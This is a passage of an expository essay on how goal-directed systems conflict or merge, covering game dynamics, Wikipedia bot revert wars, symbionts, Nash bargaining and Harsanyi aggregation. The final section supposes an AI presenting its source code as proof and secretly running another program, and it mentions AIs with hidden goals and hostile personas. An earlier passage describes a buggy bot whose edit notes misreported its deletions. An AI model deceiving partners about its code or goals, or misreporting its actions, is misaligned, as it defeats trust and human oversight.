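Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if selection removes any rare alternative once nearly all the animals use it. Write E(S, T) for the payoff of strategy S against strategy T. S is stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). Always playing dove isn't stable, because a hawk gets 4 against doves while another dove gets 2, and neither is always playing hawk, because a dove gets 0 against hawks while another hawk gets −3. Playing hawk 40% of the time is stable.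 Every strategy earns 1.2 against this mix, so its stability depends on the second condition. The mix meets it, losing 1.2 against a hawk where another hawk would lose 3, and getting 2.8 against a dove where another dove would get 2.

More dangerous fights can leave the population better off. If an injury lowers an animal's payoff by 20, only 20% of the animals are hawks and the average payoff is 1.6. If it lowers the payoff by 5, 80% are hawks and the average is 0.4. The worst case is when the loss from injury equals the value of the food, because then every animal fights and the average payoff is zero. The heat pumps, by contrast, had no way to back down, and stronger responses made their conflict more wasteful.

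Animals in Hawk–Dove know nothing about their opponents, but Scheutz simulated agents that could signal how likely they were to keep fighting over food in *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games*. Fighting used energy every round, and a fight continued until at most one agent wanted to go on. Each experiment began with two kinds of agents, 25 of each. Agents that always fought did worst and left no survivors against any other kind. They gained from meeting other kinds, but when they fought each other, the fight ended only when one ran out of energy. Agents that always left did second worst. The most successful kind eliminated every rival kind by giving way at once to any opponent that signalled more determination, and by becoming more determined after losing and less after winning.

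Scheutz also found that a poor fighting strategy could succeed if agents using it chose their opponents well. Some agents fought with a fixed probability and ignored all signals. In most of the settings tested, when these agents avoided their own kind and sought out others, they outperformed every other kind they met except the most successful one. Forecasting the damage from fighting therefore requires knowing how often each kind meets each other kind. Hawk–Dove assumes that these meetings are random.

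### Pursuit without end

In the coin-matching game from the first section, let x be the matcher's share of heads minus its share of tails, and let y be the same for the other player. If both show heads three quarters of the time, x and y are both 0.5. The matcher's average payoff is xy and the other player's is −xy. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, so x and y are zero.

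Suppose each player learns by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that would most increase its own payoff. If the step size is 0.1 and both move at once, then:

new x = x + 0.1y and new y = y − 0.1x

Squaring and adding these shows that x² + y² becomes 1.01 times as large with every step. The players' distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by about 0.5% a step, or 64% in 100 steps, and they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. Each player responds correctly to where the other was, but the other has since moved. Smaller steps slow this growth. A thousand steps of 0.01 increase the distance by only 5%, and if the players adjusted continuously they would go round the same circle forever.

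It is debatable whether this is mutual disruption. The game is zero-sum, so the players cannot both do worse than at the equilibrium, and each averages about zero over a full circle. But if each player's target is a lasting lead, neither reaches it, because the lead switches between them about every 16 steps.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that such circling is common. It studied a family of learners that favour whatever has earned the most so far, with a penalty that usually keeps their choices partly random. One member of the family follows the replicator equation. The main theorem assumes a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, and players that adjust continuously. From almost every starting point, the players then keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began. The proof uses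 a quantity that never changes, analogous to the distance in the coin game, so the players cannot spiral inwards. The result holds even if the two players use different members of the family.

If no equilibrium uses every action, the players abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and circle among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomness. But the players are no-regret learners, and in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategies of such learners approach an equilibrium. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the players had settled.

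The motion can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players learning rock–paper–scissors. Each followed its own replicator equation, and a tie gave one player a small amount, ε, at the other's expense. When ε was 0, the motion was regular. When ε was 0.5, with a win worth 1, they reported measurements for five starting points, four of which led to chaos. In the most chaotic case, a small difference doubled about every 11 units of the model's time. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that one could not predict which kind a given starting point would produce. Every path still had the same average payoff as the equilibrium, but with larger swings.

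When one player lost more from a tie than the other gained, the game was no longer zero-sum. The players then moved from rock to paper to scissors and stayed longer with each, much like the three species that took turns dominating.

Sato and colleagues doubted that regular cycles would last between clever players, because a player who could predict the other's next move would exploit it. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners would instead either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic. However, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles in groups of people who played in a laboratory against randomly chosen partners.

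Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games and found that learners settled on fixed strategies in some conditions, while in others their behavior cycled or became chaotic. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that in similar games with many possible actions, the range of conditions in which learners settle shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

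Chaos does more harm when the players' interests are aligned. Suppose a thousand drivers choose each morning between two bridges, and all respond strongly to yesterday's queues. They may all switch to the same bridge and jam it, then do the same at the other bridge, although everyone would gain from an even split. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes this kind of chaos among agents that learn with a fixed step size. Because these agents keep failing to coordinate their use of common resources, they do worse on average than they would at the equilibrium, unlike the players in rock–paper–scissors.

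### Corrections that stop the pursuit

Small changes to the learning rule can make the coin-matching players settle. The table shows their distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps of size 0.1, as a multiple of their starting distance.

| Learning rule | Distance after 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Both players step at once | 1.64 |
| They take turns, each responding to the other's latest move | Close to 1 |
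| Each extrapolates from the other's last two positions | 0.61 |
| Each tries out a step, then uses what it finds there to choose its real step | 0.61 |
| Both step at once, but each also drifts 1% of the way back to even odds | 0.61 |

The third and fourth rules are simple forms of optimistic mirror descent and the extra-gradient method. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) lists both among the methods proved to converge in zero-sum games. Each makes a player respond to its opponent's expected next strategy instead of its past ones.

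The last rule makes the players gradually forget what they have learned, much as a leaky controller discards its accumulated error. It has the same drawback, because it pulls the players towards even odds even when the equilibrium is elsewhere. If the equilibrium were at x = 0.5 and y = 0, they would settle at about 0.495 and 0.05. In more complex games, forgetting may not stop the pursuit. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* reports that learners with fading memories can still fall into cycles or chaos. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that random mistakes can suppress chaos and lead players to the equilibrium, but their model also produces cycles and chaos.

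### A game in which no rule converges

Despite these successes, no rule in a very broad class can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*. The class includes every rule that calculates the players' next strategies from their current ones, continuously and without randomness, and that never moves players away from an equilibrium. Unlike the zero-sum results, the theorem does not assume that the players try to increase their payoffs or that they don't know each other's payoffs.

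The proof uses this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. Starting at Top and Left, one can visit them all by changing one player's choice at a time: Top and Right, Middle and Right, Middle and Centre, Bottom and Centre, Bottom and Left, and back to the start. The mixtures between consecutive cells in this sequence are also equilibria, so the cells and mixtures together form a closed ring.

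No rule can steadily carry every pair of strategies to the ring. Such a rule would have to shrink the set of all possible strategies, which has no hole, onto a ring with a hole in the middle. This is impossible for the same reason that a rubber disc cannot shrink onto its own rim without tearing.

The theorem depends on a demanding definition of convergence, which requires some quantity that always falls until the players reach an equilibrium and that has the same value all along the ring. A rule could move the players straight towards one chosen equilibrium but stop them at any other they meet on the way. Every path would then end at an equilibrium, even in this game. Milionis and colleagues still do not count such a rule as convergent, because small nudges could repeatedly move the players along the ring and onto a new path across the middle. This is a sensible standard for optimizing systems,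 which have to stay on course despite disturbances.

The theorem has several exceptions:

- Random rules can escape it. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually come as close as they like to an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long.
- The ring depends on exact ties between payoffs. For any game without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues constructed a rule that converges. However, it has to calculate an equilibrium beforehand and then head straight for it, which may also take exponentially long.
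- Rules with memory, such as the optimistic one in the table, are only partly covered. The result extends to them under further assumptions, and its exact limits are unknown.

The problem remains for approximate equilibria. In a whole range of games around the ring game, no rule converges even to approximate equilibria, with an error of up to about 9% of the range of payoffs. This result needs the stronger assumption that players also stay put at every approximate equilibrium. Forecasting where two learners will end up therefore requires knowing how they learn and often where they start, as well as the game's equilibria.

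### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia's bots, programs that edit the encyclopedia automatically, seemed to be a real case of endless pursuit. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted reverts, which restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over those ten years, each bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human reverted other humans 3 times on average. The average was 24 for German bots and 185 for Portuguese bots. Some exchanges lasted for years, typically with a month between reverts.

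Bots also make far more edits than people, and a smaller proportion of their edits are reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that the high revert counts therefore did not mean bots fought more than humans. They still took the reverts as signs of disagreement, mostly between bots that maintained links between language editions. They thought the likely cause was the lack of formal coordination between the bots' owners.

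In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) found that most of the apparent fights between bots were routine maintenance. In one case, human editors changed the spacing around the dash in the title of an article on relations between Japan and the United States, and later changed it back. Each change left old links pointing to the wrong title. One bot, Xqbot, corrected them after the first change, and another, DarknessBot, corrected them after the second, restoring exactly what Xqbot had replaced. Both bots ran the same code for this task and had the same goal of pointing links to the current title, so any disagreement was between the people who chose the title.

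Of 244,793 reverts between bots on English articles, 93.2% drew no reply from the other bot on the same page. About 94% came from correcting links to renamed pages or maintaining links between languages. Geiger and Halfaker identified 1.39% as real fights, though they thought they had probably missed some. Even a large number of reverts could be harmless. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. Geiger and Halfaker explain that Wikipedia's editors had approved this in advance because a central database had made the old language links unnecessary. Tsvetkova and colleagues also believed the switch to this database had ended the conflict they observed.

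Real fights between bots vary, and the one between FrescoBot and Mathbot was closer to domination than to mutual disruption. FrescoBot shortened links that named the same page twice, while Mathbot restored the longer form whenever it updated its lists of mathematical topics. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. But Mathbot ran every day and FrescoBot only every month or two, so the longer form was on the page nearly all the time.

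In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the references, and CyberBot II damaged them again. They reverted each other 41 times in four days on one article, and 396 times in total across 15 articles. The developers agreed about what the bots should do, but the goal CyberBot II held had become the opposite of what its developer intended. Its edit notes still described the deletions as rescuing sources.

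Revert counts alone would not have distinguished these fights from maintenance, but timing helps. Fights usually involved replies within minutes or days, while routine corrections often came months or years after the original edit. In a small follow-up, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined samples of January 2019 edits by four active bots. They found several malfunctions but no conflict between bots.

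### Ruin of a shared resource

After the developer switched off CyberBot II, AnomieBOT's next repair could stay in place. But if two systems have already destroyed something they both need, removing one may come too late to help the other.

Suppose two boats fish a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever remains at the end of each season doubles by the following spring, up to that limit. Each owner wants to catch 30 tonnes a year. Alone, either could do so forever, because the 70 tonnes left behind would grow back to 100. Together they catch 60:

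| Season | Fish in spring | Total catch | Fish left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Neither boat owner is trying to stop the other, and for two seasons both catch all the fish they want. In the third season they catch 20 tonnes each, and after that nothing. If they had limited themselves to 25 tonnes each per season, the lake would have supported them indefinitely. The two farms sharing a stream could keep drawing water, though less than they wanted, because water taken this year does not reduce next year's rain. The boats' catch cannot settle at a lower level in the same way unless someone changes their plans.

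The basin of attraction determines when it is too late for one owner to save the stock by leaving. One boat catching 30 tonnes a year needs at least 60 tonnes in the lake each spring, or the stock will shrink from year to year. Two boats need 120, which is more than the lake can hold. If one owner leaves after the first season, the other starts the next spring with 80 tonnes and can keep catching 30 tonnes a year indefinitely. If the owner leaves after the second season, the other starts with 40 tonnes and empties the lake within two years.

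Restraint by one side may only delay the collapse. If one owner cuts back to 25 tonnes and the other keeps taking 30, the fish last four seasons instead of three. If the first cuts back to 20, the fish survive and the other owner gets the larger share. Catch records would be a poor warning of collapse, since catches stay at their target until the last season. Predicting it would require measuring the stock and how fast it grows back.

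### The same goal in different settings

Two systems with the same goal may disrupt each other in one setting and help each other in another. An example is two agents that each seek only control over their own future. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a measure of this control, also called empowerment, which is the most information an agent could send, through its actions, to its own later sensors. If nothing is random, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about and perceive. On an open grid where it can stay put or move in four directions, an agent has five possible outcomes after one step, or about 2.3 bits. If another agent blocks one neighbouring square, the first agent has four outcomes, or 2 bits.

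Empowerment is similar to power as Turner defined it, but it counts perceivable effects instead of averaging over many possible goals. If seeking power always led to conflict, agents that maximise empowerment should reliably get in each other's way.

Philippe Capdepuy studied what happens when several such agents share an environment. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, treat the environment as a channel that two agents send information through at once. Usually only one agent can have its maximum influence, and it leaves less for the other. In some environments, however, both can. Three simple cases show the range, with two people who each choose between two actions:

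| Shared environment | Most that either could control alone | Most that both can control together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One lamp, which changes whenever either person flips a switch | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One scale, on which each person may place a 1-kilogram weight | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| Two lamps, each with its own switch | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With a single lamp, one person can gain control only by reducing the other's. They could share control by taking turns. But if both flip their switches at random and cannot see what the other does, neither can tell from the lamp whether their own flip had any effect. Each then has zero bits of control, although either would have one bit if the other stopped. With two lamps, the same behaviour would not reduce either person's control.

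Coordination can increase how much the pair controls. If the two people at the scale agree on how often to produce each of the three possible weights, their total rises from 1.5 to about 1.58 bits. In a numerical search of simple two-action environments, Capdepuy and colleagues found none in which coordination more than doubled the total. They also proved that coordinating through a shared source of information does not increase how much information agents can send beyond what that source already contains.

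Salge and colleagues report that selfish agents can end up in something like a zero-sum conflict, reach high empowerment together, or settle into arrangements that resemble Nash equilibria. When they wrote, nobody had a formal way to classify settings by the result they lead to.

In one of Capdepuy's simulations, agents on a grid could sense only how many other agents were in each direction. An agent alone would sense no difference whatever it did, so it needed neighbours to have any empowerment, but in a dense crowd it could hardly move. When Capdepuy and colleagues evolved agents to maximise only their own empowerment, the agents formed structures that kept them close enough to sense each other but left them room to move.

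## When two systems come to share one goal

Suppose the two farm owners have stopped wrecking each other's sluices, and each now waters three quarters of their land. This could be a truce, a trade or a merger. In a truce, each owner holds back because they would lose too much by fighting. In a trade, the upstream owner lets water through in return for something, such as hay. In a merger, one company decides which fields in the valley most need water.

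A truce, a trade and a merger respond differently when the balance of power changes. Suppose the upstream farm gets a new sluice that nobody downstream can damage. If the farms only had a truce, the upstream owner will take more water. If they were trading, the upstream owner will ask for more hay. If they had merged, the company has no reason to change anything, because the sluice doesn't affect which fields need water. The company would also stop a manager who tried to use the sluice for the old upstream farm alone. The test of a merger is whether the joined system would still defend the combined goal after the balance of power changed.

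Two systems can produce an average of their separate outcomes without sharing a goal. The office with two heat pumps stayed at 19.4 degrees, but if one pump becomes stronger, the temperature moves towards that pump's set point. Two shops that both keep their prices high may look like one firm, but each would still take the other's customers if it could. The species in Tikhonov's communities survived or died out together, although each was only feeding itself.

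### Amoebae that came to need their infection

In 1967, Kwang Jeon and Joan Lorch reported that bacteria had spontaneously infected a strain of the single-celled *Amoeba proteus*. *Addictive manipulation* (Castelli, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) reviews what happened when researchers put these bacteria into healthy amoebae. The infected cells were smaller, more fragile and slower to grow, and some died. The survivors' descendants became healthier, but antibiotics that killed the bacteria then killed the amoebae too. *Gene switching in Amoeba proteus caused by endosymbiotic bacteria* (Jeon and Jeon, 2004) reports that each amoeba in the established strain contains about 42,000 bacteria, and that newly infected amoebae become dependent on the bacteria within 18 months, or about 200 cell generations.

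Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, removed the bacteria by keeping the amoebae at 26.5 degrees. Injecting new bacteria could save the dying cells at first, but not after long deprivation. The nucleus of a deprived amoeba still worked when they moved it into a normal cell. A healthy nucleus did not save a deprived cell, so the damage was in the rest of the cell.

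Part of the explanation may be that the amoeba stops making an enzyme. Jeon and Jeon (2003), in *Characterization of sams Genes of Amoeba proteus and the Endosymbiotic X-Bacteria*, found that the amoeba's own supply fell to almost nothing within four weeks of infection, although its gene for the enzyme was intact and identical to the one in uninfected amoebae. The bacteria have their own version of the gene, and the infected cells kept about 47% of the enzyme's activity, apparently from another source.

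Removing one side was a good test of whether a host was using its symbiont, but here it can make a dependent amoeba look as if it benefits from its bacteria. The amoeba does worse without them, yet one that had never carried them would be fine. Castelli and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as addiction, arguing that the bacterium makes itself hard to remove without necessarily providing any benefit. Their best evidence is that when researchers transferred the bacteria to other amoebae, harm was again followed by dependence, which suggests that the bacterium causes this pattern. The mechanism is still unknown, and they accept that the experiments may instead have created a mutually beneficial partnership.

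When two systems depend on each other, each has a reason to preserve the other, even if their goals conflict. For their interests to align more closely, they also need to succeed or fail together.

### Symbionts that share their host's future

A symbiont, an organism that lives in close association with another, can reach new hosts in two ways. If it passes from parent to offspring, it multiplies only when its host does. If it can infect unrelated hosts, it may gain by using up the current one.

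Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, using a bacterium that can pass from an amoeba to its offspring or escape and infect other amoebae. They divided one starting population into two groups. In one, they let infected amoebae keep dividing and removed any bacteria that escaped into the liquid each day, so almost all transmission was from parent to offspring. In the other, they collected the escaped bacteria every week, used them to infect fresh amoebae and discarded the old hosts.

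After 14 months, or more than 500 bacterial generations, researchers put both kinds of bacteria into amoebae that had never been infected. Amoebae infected with the inherited bacteria grew about as fast as uninfected ones, while those infected with the bacteria that had moved between hosts grew about half as fast. Six hours after infection, these bacteria were also twice as numerous inside their hosts as the inherited kind. Most of the genetic difference between the two kinds came from selection on variants that already existed in the starting population, rather than from new mutations.

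The experiment resembles the test with the farms, because it gave one group of bacteria a way to succeed without their hosts, and that group became more harmful. In the other group, sharing the host's future kept the bacteria almost harmless but did not make them helpful.

Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, compared 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria and found that hosts suffered most from losing symbionts that they inherited and that supplied them with nutrients. Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, give two possible reasons why inherited symbionts tend to be more helpful. Inheritance ties the symbionts' success to the host's, and it also makes the symbionts inside one host close relatives, which favours cooperation among them. But symbionts can be helpful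 without being inherited. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* lists helpful symbionts that regularly move between hosts, including gut microbes and the glowing bacteria of squid.

Inherited symbionts can still be in conflict with their hosts. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in insects, passes from mothers to their young through the egg. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, the embryos die. This gives infected females an advantage over uninfected ones, so the bacterium spreads even though some hosts lose their offspring. In *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, Hoffmann and Cooper (2024) caution that researchers often assume such harms without demonstrating them. They also note that theory predicts this kind of embryo killing will weaken over time.

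*Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) models the conflict that remains when neither partner can live alone. In the model, each step a symbiont takes towards generosity multiplies the host's fitness by e^α and the symbiont's by e^−β. If α and β are both 0.01, the host gains about 1%, but the generous symbiont loses about 1% relative to its neighbours in the same cell. Selection between hosts therefore favours generosity, but selection within each host works against it.

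In the model, symbionts usually evolve to take more from their hosts, especially if each host contains many symbionts, or if symbionts can move between hosts or mutate or reproduce faster than them. Hosts also evolve to take more from their symbionts, but often end up no better off than when they started. The two sides' goals can align if symbionts pass only from parent hosts to their offspring, but only if the host population is above a critical size. In smaller populations, chance outweighs selection between hosts.

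Mitochondria, which supply energy to plant and animal cells, are closer to a merger. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the ancestors of mitochondria may have been parasites. The host moved its energy production into them, and many of their genes moved into the host's nucleus, so neither could survive without the other.

### Bargaining instead of war

Systems that can foresee a fight may be able to merge on purpose. *Values handshakes* quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander, in which one powerful AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into thumbtacks. If they fought, either could lose everything, both would spend resources on weapons, and even the winner might end up too weak to do much. Both might do better by agreeing on what to build.

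Suppose two parties, A and B, dispute 100 units of some resource. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, but the war would destroy 30 units. A can expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 units from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 70 = 28. Any peaceful division that gives A between 42 and 72 units leaves neither side worse off than fighting would.

John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for choosing among such divisions. The parties should maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal:

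(a − 42) × (b − 28), with a + b = 100

The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so each side gains half of the 30 units that peace saves, which leaves A with 57 and B with 43. Nash showed that maximizing the product is the only rule that meets four conditions: it wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions equally, does not depend on the units in which either party measures its utility, and gives the same answer if someone removes options that the parties would not have chosen.

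So far this is a trade, and A would do better by breaking it if its chance of winning rose to 90%. War would then give A 63 units and B 7, while a new Nash bargain would give them 78 and 22. But the original division remains better than war for both sides as long as A's chance of winning is between about 39% and 81%. An observer who tested the agreement with a change inside that range could mistake the trade for a merger.

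### What a combined goal has to look like

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a merged system must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His theorem concerns lotteries, or sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out the premises:

1. Each member has von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, meaning that one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the member always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.
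2. The merged system has preferences of the same kind.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged system.

It follows that the merged system's utility, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices, is:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

The weights could still be negative, so the merged system might even work against its members' goals. Stronger versions of the third premise rule out negative weights.

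| What the third premise requires | What follows for the weights |
| --- | --- |
| If all members are indifferent, so is the merged system | They can be positive, negative or zero |
| Also, if every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the merged system | None is negative |
| Also, if at least one of those members strictly prefers it, so does the merged system | All are positive |

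If, for each member, there is some choice that matters only to that member, the weights are also unique up to a common scale.

A merged system that adds a goal of its own, such as equality, can end up acting against the wishes of every member. Suppose it can either give each of its two members 49 units or toss a coin to decide which one gets 100. If the members care only about their expected number of units, both prefer the coin toss, which is worth 50 to each. A system that gives equality enough weight will still choose 49 each. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about designing an AI to serve all of humanity, uses this kind of conflict to argue for a weighted sum.

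The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. Utilities have no natural unit, so doubling all of A's numbers and halving A's weight changes nothing. A bargain has to set the weights, and this can be surprisingly difficult. Suppose A and B each value every unit equally, and the merged system gives A's utility a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w. If A gets a units, the total is:

wa + (1 − w)(100 − a) = 100(1 − w) + (2w − 1)a

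If w is above 0.5, the total rises with every unit A gets, so A should get all 100 units. If w is below 0.5, B should get all of them. Weights of 0.57 and 0.43 would therefore give A all 100 units, not 57. At exactly 0.5, every division scores the same. The system could then choose 57 and 43, but it would have no reason to keep that division rather than switch to another.

A lottery can solve part of the problem. Before merging, the parties could toss a biased coin that gives A a 57% chance of winning. If A wins, they build a system that gives A's goal a weight of 0.51 and B's a weight of 0.49. If B wins, they reverse the weights. The winner gets all 100 disputed units, so before the toss A can expect 57 units on average and B 43. The loser's goal still has a weight of 0.49, which matters for anything the winner wants less than the loser does.

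In the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one participant objects that the fairness in this solution comes from the coin toss. The parties wanted a fair chance for each, but the system they build doesn't value fairness. It can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both possible results, because the expected utility of the toss lies between theirs. The system therefore doesn't embody what the parties jointly wanted. The objection seems right, and the loser of the toss also has to accept getting none of the disputed units.

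Diminishing returns solve the problem more naturally. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of the number of units it gets, so the first unit matters much more than the hundredth. War then becomes less attractive because it is risky. A 60% chance of 70 units is worth the same to A as a certain 25, and B's 40% chance is worth a certain 11. The Nash bargain now gives A about 58 units and B about 42. That division is the merged system's single best choice if it gives A's utility a weight of 0.54 and B's a weight of 0.46. If someone moved units from one side to the other, the system would try to move them back.

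### Partners who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what happens when they don't. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

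Splitting the cake would give each of them 20. Instead, they could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could not deliver this, because it would have no reason to choose between them based on the cake's colour.

Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, with each party judging by its own beliefs. They proved that an agent following such a policy must weigh each party's expected utility by:

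starting weight × the probability that the party had given to what the agent has since observed

The agent also has to use each party's own beliefs when it estimates how good an action would be for that party. Suppose A had given each of three observations a probability of 80%, and B had given each 40%. A's weight doubles relative to B's with each observation, so if the weights started equal, A's is now eight times B's. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's.

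Each party finds such an agreement attractive because it expects to win the bet, but they can't both be right. If the cakes are in fact equally likely to be red or green, Alice and Bob average 15 each, which is less than they would get by always sharing. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the disagreement made each party doubt its own beliefs, they might prefer to split the cake.

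Critch and Russell add that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing from the robot and might want to switch it off. If he can do that, the arrangement is closer to a trade than a merger, even if the robot follows its instructions faithfully.

### When every member can gain

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when joining a larger agent can benefit every member. They treat an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. An agent's welfare is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. An agent gains by joining if its average welfare is higher when outcomes follow the group's probabilities than when they follow its own.

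They compare two ways of combining agents. Linear pooling averages their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of that agent's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It corresponds to adding utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose two agents with equal weights have the same favourite outcome but different second choices:

| Whose probabilities apply | Shared favourite | A's second choice | B's second choice | A's welfare | B's welfare |
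| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 | −1.07 |
| B's | 80% | 1% | 19% | −1.07 | −0.54 |
| Linear pool | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Logarithmic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Each agent does better under the logarithmic pool than if its own probabilities applied, because each strongly opposes the other's second choice, and the shared favourite gains most of the probability that those second choices lose. Linear pooling is like drawing lots to decide whose probabilities apply. Lee, Kondor and Ngo proved that linear pooling can never benefit one agent without making another worse off.

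They also proved that two agents with different probabilities can't both gain if there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose one agent gives the first outcome 90% and the other gives it 60%. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives it about 79%. The second agent gains from this, but the first would gain only from a probability above 90%. With three or more outcomes, all members can gain, as in the table, but some groups are incompatible whatever weights they use.

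These results compare joining with getting one's own way, but a party in a conflict wouldn't get its own way just by refusing to join. If the two agents in the last example would otherwise fight, with an equal chance of winning, the first outcome would have an overall probability of 75%. Both agents favour that outcome, so both would prefer the pool's 79%, even without counting the damage from fighting. The impossibility result for two outcomes therefore doesn't rule out a merger that is better than war for both sides.

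Lee, Kondor and Ngo construct a case in which an agent gains from a merger but one of its subagents loses. Similarly, two companies might gain from merging while one company's research department does worse. It is also hard to tell from the result whether a merger took place, because any set of probabilities in which every outcome is possible is the logarithmic pool of many different sets of subagents. Finding one such set therefore gives no evidence of how the agent formed.

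If a pool benefits all its members, any pool close enough to it can also be divided into members that all benefit, although those members may differ slightly from the originals. This stability is weaker than the test of a merger requires, since it doesn't show that the original members would defend the pool after one became stronger. According to a related theorem, a large enough increase in one member's weight forces up the weight of at least one member that opposes it, provided the group's overall behaviour stays close to what it was and no member on the same side loses weight. Lee, Kondor and Ngo suggest this could explain why training a language model to be helpful sometimes makes it easier to elicit a hostile persona. They present this as a theoretical baseline and have not identified such personas inside a real model.

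### Obstacles to merger

All these agreements assume that the parties can trust what they are joining. Suppose A and B agree to build a system with a combined goal and hand over their resources to it. B could secretly keep a tenth of its resources and attack later. An AI could offer its source code as proof of what it will do, but then run a different program. The best solution is for the parties to build the new system together, inspect every part and transfer their resources in small steps. They then don't have to trust each other's existing machinery, and neither risks much at any one time. This protects against dishonesty about the new system much better than it protects against undeclared resources.

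Hidden goals would remain a problem even if every promise were enforceable. The mathematics above starts from utility functions, but a neural network may have no place where anyone could read its goal, and its own reports about that goal could be mistaken. Some supporters of the merger argument reply that capable AIs will eventually make their goals explicit because clear goals are easier to protect and negotiate over, though this is speculative. They also reply that the parties could negotiate over the design of a successor without writing down a complete utility function, much as people draft constitutions without agreeing on everything they value. But each side would still need to predict what the successor will do, which gets harder as the successor becomes more capable than the systems inspecting it.

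Shifting power can cause a war even when nobody hides anything. Suppose A and B can divide the 100 units only next year, and by then A's chance of winning a war will have risen from 60% to 90%. B can expect 28 units from fighting now but only 22 from next year's bargain. A would promise B 43 to avoid a war, but next year A could expect 63 from fighting, so it would have no reason to keep a promise that left it only 57. B therefore attacks now. A real merger would solve this problem if completed now, while both were strong, because there would be no separate A to exploit its strength next year. The ancestors of mitochondria became bound to their hosts in a similar way, by losing the ability to live alone. A slow transfer of resources protects against cheating but leaves more time for the balance of power to shift.

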